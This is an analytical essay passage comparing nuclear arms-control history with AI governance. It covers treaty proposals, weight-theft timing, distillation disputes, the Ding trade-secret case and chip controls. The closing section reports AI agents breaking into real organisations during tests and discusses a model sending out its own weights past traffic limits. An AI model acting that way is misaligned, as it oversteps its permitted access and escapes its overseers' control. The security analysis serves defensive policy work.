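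American officials had briefly considered a less rigid sequence of stages. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed starting with scientific exchange, then adding inspection and a gradual exchange of know-how, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a harder line but changed his mind when he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. A State Department committee then added that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, and Byrnes presented this version in Moscow in December. In 1948 Soviet diplomats proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and a control agreement take effect at the same time. They still refused international ownership of the plants, and by then neither government trusted the other.

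### Why it failed

Many American accounts blame the plan's failure on Stalin's determination to have a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment says he was unwilling to accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in an American advantage, and that he was close to having his own weapon. He was not very close, since Kurchatov started his first small reactor only in the month of the vote. But in January 1946, before either American plan existed, Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Historians think Moscow put forward the Gromyko Plan mainly for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the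 American programme.

Because this evidence comes from the Soviet response to an unattractive offer, it does not show how Stalin would have answered a better one. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected the Baruch Plan at once. Oppenheimer called Baruch's proposal "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He accepted that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but thought Americans should also ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on a UN forum without real diplomatic power.

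The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the United States had one, and any workable plan left the United States ahead for years. A fairer schedule would have reduced his reasons to refuse, but he would still have had to let foreigners own Soviet mines, where prisoners did some of the digging, and it is hard to imagine him agreeing to that on any schedule. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Truman's government had also given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

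Secrecy did some of the damage, though probably less than its critics claim. Barnard and colleagues said security rules kept them from printing all the facts they had relied on, so few outsiders could have checked what they wrote about denaturing, and the State Department later had to correct the impression it gave. Zaidi and Dafoe also list secrecy, muddled policymaking and security worries among the things that can undermine support for international control. In August 1946, during the talks, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the United States from sharing its secrets even with Britain. Oppenheimer complained that politicians advocated openness while guarding nuclear secrets. A Soviet diplomat could fairly doubt that a country unwilling to trust its closest ally with information would hand everything to the United Nations.

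But secrecy can't have been the main cause, because Stalin's spies had told him most of what Washington was hiding. Secrecy kept more from American citizens, legislators and allies than from the Soviet government, which Washington had to persuade. If Washington had published every fact behind the plan, Soviet officials would still have objected to the survey and the American bombs.

The veto was the most contentious issue in the talks and probably the least important. If the Soviet Union had signed the Baruch Plan and then built bombs, other governments could have punished it only by threatening war, which they could have done with or without a Security Council vote. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the clause Baruch fought for, which would have removed the veto over punishing violations, was probably worthless strategically. A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that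 control terms under discussion at the United Nations already recognised a possible right of self-defence against a grave violation. Baruch's supporters could reply that without the clause a great power could have blocked punishment for its own violations. That is a fair complaint about the Security Council, but it had no bearing on whether Stalin would accept foreign-owned plants.

Sokolski traces the problem further back, to the fear behind both American plans. Both assumed that the next war would begin with a surprise attack on cities and that whoever struck first would win. If so, even a few hidden bombs could be decisive, and only very tight controls would be enough. The same fear made Americans distrust the Soviets too much to rely on any agreement with them. Sokolski thinks American planners underrated deterrence and defence. With a stockpile of under 20 bombs in 1947, no country could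 have ended a war in a day, so a control system that missed a few bombs might have been tolerable. But the planners were thinking about the stockpiles of ten years later, which did grow past 10,000 warheads.

### Proposals for a similar plan for AI

Some people read the story of 1946 as a near miss and want governments to try again with AI. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI campaigns for a treaty under that name. The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a complete sample treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so. Governments would locate and monitor existing AI chips, limit the size of training runs, and forbid some research. The treaty would take effect in stages.

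As in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, inspectors who found a large, undeclared stock of chips would not need to prove what the owner wanted it for, because hiding it would already be a violation. This works only if inspectors can count chips as reliably as the consultants hoped to count uranium mines. There would also be no equivalent of the year's warning after a seizure, because a government that took over a data centre with a finished model inside could use the model the same day. Under a treaty that limited training, inspectors would therefore have to catch a violator before the model was complete.

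In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), RAND researcher Michael Vermeer argues that the nuclear model suits a kind of AI only if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. The most powerful models of 2026 probably meet all three conditions during training. A small copied model that runs on a few machines fails the last two. Vermeer also finds that governments have had far more trouble governing information than physical objects, which is a reason to build a treaty around chips.

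Treaty supporters have some advantages over Baruch. No country has superintelligence yet, so none would have to hand over a weapon it already owns. The United States leads China by months, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union was three years from a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that today's great powers know much more about one another than the United States and Soviet Union did, and that their economic systems are less directly opposed. All this should make it easier to settle who goes first.

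The Soviet objection would still need an answer, because a halt keeps each country where it is. If the United States has more and better chips when the treaty takes effect, a Chinese official could object, as the Soviets did, that the other side offered to be fair after securing its lead. Washington could answer by easing its export controls on chips as China admitted inspectors, or by halting first. American critics would then say what Baruch's supporters said about the Gromyko Plan, that the country had given up a real advantage for a promise.

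Only some of the conditions that made the 1946 plans thinkable are present today. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that radical proposals became official policy when a new technology looked highly disruptive and people felt that ordinary politics had failed. In 1946 a war had just killed tens of millions, and people had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The dangers of AI are more theoretical, although the break-in at Hugging Face made them less so. Most of the people in charge of AI also work for private companies, whereas in 1946 governments owned atomic technology and could in principle give it away.

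*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants limits on the most powerful AI systems, argues that national pride makes governments resist giving up sovereignty even when everyone would gain. An AI treaty should therefore make it politically easier for them. That seems right, but the paper also describes the loss of power in arms control as largely symbolic, which does not fit the plans of 1946. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a foreign body would have owned Soviet mines and sent surveyors through Soviet territory. The paper contrasts the Baruch Plan's failure with the SALT agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union began to sign in 1972 to limit their missiles. Those agreements required much less, because each country could count the other's missile silos from its own satellites and neither had to admit inspectors.

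### Control while one side leads

The opposite reading is that no government accepts control while its rival is ahead, and that serious agreements must wait until each side can badly hurt the other. The dates fit this reading. The first limits on missiles came when both countries had thousands of warheads, and the Soviet Union let American inspectors onto its missile sites only after a 1987 treaty. The preface to Congress's 1972 study of the Baruch Plan, on govinfo, called the new agreements a welcome sign that the costly competition might be near its end.

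If this reading is correct, Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and offer terms afterwards would fail with China, as the American monopoly failed with the Soviet Union in 1946. *Superintelligence Strategy* fits the history better because it assumes that rivals can sabotage each other's projects, which makes both sides vulnerable from the start. Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligence would give a far more decisive advantage than a few bombs did, so a rival would have no choice but to accept. That may be true, but accepting would then amount to surrender, and, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack first.

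AI may also never create the kind of mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons did. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, so two rivals can stop at roughly equal numbers without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI, where a somewhat better system might always be worth having. Two countries with equally capable models one year could be far apart the next. Anyone who wants to wait for a balance before negotiating would have to explain how it would last.

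### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows

Supporters of an AI treaty cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as proof that countries will accept inspections and give up a powerful weapon. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Only ten have built nuclear weapons, although dozens could have, and South Africa dismantled its own. Sceptics answer that the treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech, by which time the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other.

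The sceptics are right about the date, but the treaty is a poor example of their rule. It required almost nothing of the two leading powers, which drafted it together. They kept their weapons and secrets and promised to negotiate about disarmament, while only countries without a bomb had to accept inspectors. The treaty therefore preserved the lead of five states, yet most other countries signed it. In return, they got help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. Control can evidently work while one side leads, as long as the other is not trying to catch up.

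This suggests that Aschenbrenner may be right to take the treaty as a model for dealing with smaller countries but wrong to expect it to help with China. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power. Its government still denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly, and did not join until 1992.

Summerscales blames Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the civilian half of the bargain, for helping several countries towards weapons. India is a clear example, since it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Vermeer grants that the programme probably sped up the spread of weapons but credits it with many of the rules that now restrain them. Anyone who would share AI models with other countries in return for good behaviour should expect some recipients to keep the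 models and stop behaving well.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a much weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority. It inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. The agency has done better than they predicted, partly because satellites, air sampling and seismic instruments now let inspectors detect things that nobody could have detected from outside in 1946. It has also had failures, including North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and then tested a bomb in 2006.

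### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

When the blogger Signore Galilei published *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* in June 2026, people were divided over whether to race ahead with AI, pause or look for partial measures. He concludes from the Baruch Plan that a limited agency with a narrow job may be far more feasible than one body with a monopoly on a dangerous technology. He also thinks that good people can negotiate in good faith and still get nowhere, particularly with dictatorships. The International Atomic Energy Agency supports his first point, though it was founded after the arms race had begun and did not stop it.

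In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The proposal emphasised sharing the technology and coordinating rules, especially to benefit poorer countries, rather than halting the most advanced work. An American who wants a treaty to stop superintelligence might see this as a new Gromyko Plan, a popular offer that avoids the difficult part. As long as Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips, a Chinese reader might see American talk of slowing down in much the same way.

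In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. This dialogue is closer to what Oppenheimer wanted than the UN commission was, because the two governments that matter most can talk directly, without ten others voting. Talking about AI does not require either to slow down or admit an inspector. They will face the hard question of 1946, who gives up something first, only if they try to agree on limits. They might then start with steps that either could reverse, such as giving notice of large training runs or reporting accidents, and postpone any disclosure that could not be taken back.

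## How weights, chips and research ideas spread compared with uranium and bomb designs

The planners of 1946 thought they could control the bomb because every bomb needs uranium, which is mined at places inspectors can visit. Weights, algorithmic insights and compute behave differently from uranium, and from one another, when stolen. The table below compares these three with two atomic assets. The times in its last column are rough and assume the thief is a capable government.

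| | Can a thief copy it? | Would the owner notice? | Can inspectors count it? | What else does the thief need? | Time from theft to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No, every kilogram has to come out of a plant | Usually, because the store holds less | Yes, by weight, if they know where the plants are | A design, explosives and a skilled team | Days to months |
| Bomb design | Yes, even by hand | Often not for years | No | Fissile material, and so mines and plants | About four years for the Soviet Union |
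| Weights | Yes, exactly | Only from access or network logs, because the original stays in place | No | Enough chips to run the model | Hours or days |
| Algorithmic insights | Yes, sometimes in a sentence | Rarely | No | Chips, data and engineers | Weeks or months, until the next training run |
| Compute | No, but a thief can use it from a distance | Yes if chips vanish, often not if a buyer passes them on | In principle, though smugglers hide many | Power, and either weights or a training method | Days to run a model, months to train one |

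The IAEA assumes that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so stolen plutonium is dangerous almost at once. The owner's main protection is that a theft leaves less metal in the store. But at a plant that processes tonnes of plutonium a year, measurement errors can exceed the amount in a bomb. A spy can copy a bomb design without removing anything, so checking the inventory would not reveal the theft.

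Model weights combine the worst security weakness of bomb designs with that of plutonium. A thief can copy them as quietly as Klaus Fuchs copied out his reports, and can use them about as quickly as stolen plutonium.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The owner of a weight file has one physical advantage over a thief, the file's size. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, and the lab stores each one in a single byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the thief's connection in bits per second gives the time needed to copy the file.

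| Speed of outgoing connection | Seconds needed | Time for the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 800 | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 80,000 | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 8,000,000 | About 93 days |

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, bases much of his case for protecting weights on their size. He treats a trillion parameters as a conservative figure for a leading model. He adds that almost nobody needs direct access to the file, including most of the lab's own researchers, who can work by sending the model questions. A lab can therefore put a "speed limit" on data leaving the machines that hold the weights without getting in most people's way.

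If a lab limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, an intruder who could otherwise copy the model's weights in a day has to stay undetected for three months. Half of the weights file would probably be nearly useless, whereas half of Fuchs's notes would still have helped Kurchatov. The limit gives the lab's security staff much longer to notice the steady stream of data and cut it off, but it does not make theft impossible.

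A speed limit is harder to apply where the model serves customers, because its answers also have to leave the data centre. A token takes up roughly four bytes of text, so a data centre that produced a million tokens a second would send out 32 megabits a second in answers. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need less than three days to steal them. Brundage suggests letting through only approved kinds of queries and responses, up to a set daily volume, and reviewing anything else. A lab would also have to count traffic across all its sites, since ten sites leaking 1 megabit a second each would lose the file in about nine days. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can also shrink the file, for example by storing each parameter in half a byte. Limits on network traffic also don't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a terabyte drive.

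The Soviet Union needed about four years after the theft to test a bomb based on the stolen design, so the United States kept its monopoly for most of the more than four years it took to learn about Fuchs. A thief can use model weights soon after stealing them, so nearly all of the delay has to come from the owner making them hard to steal. A lab that discovers the theft a week too late has probably lost whatever lead the model gave it over that thief.

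### How soon rivals catch up anyway

Someone who steals a model gains only the time it would have taken to get an equally good one some other way, and open-weight models give a rough measure of that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months and 7 points. The change is too small to say whether the gap is growing.

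The scores behind these averages are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The error range on each score is about ten points wide, so models this close could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

Other evidence suggests that the lag is longer than four months, at least for some abilities. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on hacking tasks, and in September one of about seven months on reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public tests seemed to understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them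 often reach open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

These figures limit the value of a slow theft. If the weights take 93 days to steal and an equivalent open model arrives after four months, the thief gains about a month. For hacking skills the gain would be three or four months, which may matter a good deal to an intelligence agency. Epoch compares mostly public models, so the calculation leaves out those a company never releases. A thief who stole an internal model could gain much more time.

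Open-weight developers catch up by making their own discoveries, reading published papers, hiring people from rivals and training on other companies' models. Nobody has separated the effects of these, so we can't tell from their lag how much secrecy contributes to a lead.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation gets around the speed limit because it doesn't require copying the weights file. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on a large scale. By Anthropic's count, they held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

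Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers who ran networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which gave DeepSeek examples of reasoning to train on. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

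If the answers averaged a thousand tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would come to about 64 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the terabyte file, and would take about six days to send at 1 megabit a second. The data is small, so a lab that wants to stop distillation has to notice who is asking and what they ask for. Anthropic describes looking for thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability.

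The US government took up the complaint in July. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot credited its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September several American agencies issued a joint advisory, and the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers use everywhere, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-owned newspaper.

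The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic writes that AI companies routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about false accounts, broken terms of service and the scale of the distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It published no account data that an outsider could check, and Kratsios released none of the intelligence behind his claim.

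Independent evidence shows that distillation is widespread but doesn't settle the charges against particular companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, and found researchers and firms training models on American models' answers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Straits Times article that carried the review, adds that distillation transfers selected skills to smaller, cheaper models, but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power. Brundage had made a similar point about DeepSeek's R1, which fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests even if its developers had trained it partly on o1's answers, which nobody had proved.

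Nobody in the 1940s could have copied a bomb by observing how it behaved. American scientists learned from fallout in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb, but the fallout did not show how to build one. AI companies, however, sell access to their models' outputs, and a buyer can train another model on those outputs.

### The Google engineer's files

Proven thefts from AI companies are much rarer than accusations. The best documented is the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cites. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. If model weights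 correspond to the bomb, these trade secrets correspond to plans of the factory, because they concerned the machinery for training models.

While still at Google, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document he circulated claimed experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his identification card at Google so he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. They first charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began.

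A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, compared with the fourteen years a British court gave Fuchs, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as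 $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

The Ding case both supports and weakens the argument for stronger security. Ding was neither a trained spy nor, on the evidence, working for a government, yet he copied files for about a year, so a professional could presumably do better. But the Justice Department says only that he used the files in investor pitches and job applications. It does not mention a working supercomputer, for which he would still have needed the chips.

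### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Documents like Ding's leave a trace when somebody uploads them, but much of what a lab knows never has to pass through a computer. A 500-word explanation of a new training method takes up about three thousand bytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could send in a fortieth of a second. A researcher could also remember it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, most of them taken over from RAND's earlier work on weights. They added six that matter mainly for ideas:

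- reading over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- watching or listening from inside it;
- drawing information out of staff in conversation;
- learning from former employees;
- corrupting training data so that a model later gives away what it has learned.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Weights are valuable, but the size of the file protects them a little. The design of the transformer changed the field, yet participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An idea is easier to keep secret if few people need it for their work, if it lies in tens of thousands of lines of code that nobody can memorise, or if outsiders cannot infer it from the model's behaviour.

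The experts at the workshop thought that even the weakest attackers could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, which succeed because of the defender's mistakes. They also worried about the lab's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may tell a user about a project he has no permission to see, accidentally undoing compartmentalisation. The findings come from asking the experts whether each route was feasible at each level of attacker, not from counting real thefts.

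Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab might aim for the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its ideas. This seems sensible when the lab's ideas will be common knowledge within months, but it is riskier when the lab has an idea that others would not find for years. Protecting the weights also protects some of the ideas, because a thief who takes the weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them.

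### Compute as the new uranium

If ideas leak and weights can be copied, only the hardware is left to guard. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares compute with uranium. They give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs need many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect them. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from particular users. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A handful of companies control the supply.

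The supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of uranium was. Prospectors broke Groves's uranium monopoly by finding new deposits, but advanced chips have to be manufactured. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. A rival can eventually learn to make both the machines and the chips, and China is trying, but that takes years of engineering.

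Sastry and colleagues also named the limits of their idea. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold catches less each year. Some dangerous models may be small and specialised, and need little compute. Controls can also invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power in whoever runs them, so Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to leave ordinary computing alone and watch only the largest AI projects.

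A country that wants bombs has to hold the uranium, whereas a company in Beijing can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, while plutonium made in 1949 would still work in a bomb. A government that cuts off the supply of chips therefore gains more each year the cutoff lasts.

The record of American export controls since 2022 shows how hard that is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The consultants of 1946 would not have trusted a survey of uranium mines with so wide a range. Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models.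 Using chips in Thailand would not require smuggling.

The US government has also been inconsistent. At the end of 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China more powerful chips, then on 16 November 2026 it announced tighter restrictions.

Critics of the chip controls cite DeepSeek and Moonshot as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic replies that part of these companies' progress came from distilling American models, and that distilling on such a scale itself takes advanced chips. Moonshot's own expectations are better evidence that chips matter. The company usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that forecast is right, cutting off the overseas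 chips would delay Moonshot's next model by at least six months, which is longer than the average lag of open-weight models. Perfect secrecy about ideas might not delay it as much. The controls would have to reach rented chips in other countries, though, and so far they have not done so reliably.

As with uranium, much depends on compute, but AI chips are bought and shipped like ordinary goods. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international register of AI chips, which would help to track them. Inspectors could check a buyer's stock against the makers' sales records, much as accountants at a plutonium plant compare what went in with what came out.

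### Whether security is worth the cost

Some people in the industry accept all of this and conclude that labs should not try to keep out hostile states. Brundage, half in jest, calls them "security doomers". They think that no lab can stop a determined state, or that stopping one would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

Sceptics of strict security at AI labs argue that attackers need to succeed only once. The Stuxnet computer virus, which America and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost about a billion dollars and got into a plant that Iran had worked hard to protect. AI companies also depend on many suppliers of chips and code. The sceptics add that security would slow research, because compartmentalisation leaves fewer people working on each problem and security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers. No company leads its closest competitor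 by more than a few months, so one that slowed its research by half for the sake of security would fall behind, and perhaps also lose researchers to a competitor.

How long a lab keeps its lead depends partly on how much security slows its work. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a rival who keeps working at the old pace. If light security slows the lab by 10 per cent, it loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts 40 months. If the most severe measures slow it by 50 per cent, the lead is gone in eight months. An unguarded lab might lose the same lead to theft in one night, so light security is easy to justify even when the lead is short.

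Brundage would protect less. He thinks guarding most algorithmic ideas would be too costly, since people can carry them in their heads, and he would concentrate on the weights of the few most capable models. He would combine the limits on outgoing traffic with guards and a rule that several people must approve any transfer, much as RAND's higher levels do. He wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one. He also wants governments to fund research on chips that keep data encrypted while processing it, and free, well-documented software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it. Companies would then share the cost instead of each paying alone.

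He offers two examples of security that works. Nuclear powers have kept thieves away from their warheads for decades while keeping the weapons ready to use. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites hold private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people rely on those keys every day. The warheads are a weak comparison, as he partly admits, because nobody uses them. The keys are a better one, though a company can lock a key in a single device, while a popular model has to run on thousands of chips in many places.

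Brundage seems right that the fatalists ask too much of security. A defence that fails against a billion-dollar operation may still keep out criminals, disgruntled staff and less ambitious operations by foreign governments. But early in 2025 he expected American companies to be "even further along" by the time DeepSeek trained models costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average lag of open-weight models has stayed at a few months since then. If it stays there, a government has less reason to spend a billion dollars to steal a model when it can soon download an equivalent, and a lab has less reason to pay for the strongest defence. The argument for that defence then depends on internal models that are much better than anything public, or on abilities such as hacking, which a thief could use to do serious damage within a few months.

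### Models that act outside their limits

AI labs also face a threat that did not exist at Los Alamos. The army had to keep people away from the plutonium, while AI labs guard software that can itself break into other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. In neither case had anyone stolen anything from the lab.

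The closest 1940s parallel to an AI agent is a trusted insider like Fuchs, since an agent may have an employee's access to code and documents. But the FBI cannot investigate a model's past associations, and a lab can run thousands of copies of the same agent, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow a model trying to send out its own weights, as they slow a thief, but fences, clearances and travel rules would do nothing to stop it. Complete isolation would work against both thieves and models, but customers pay for agents that can use the internet, so a company can isolate a model far more easily during testing than after it goes on sale.
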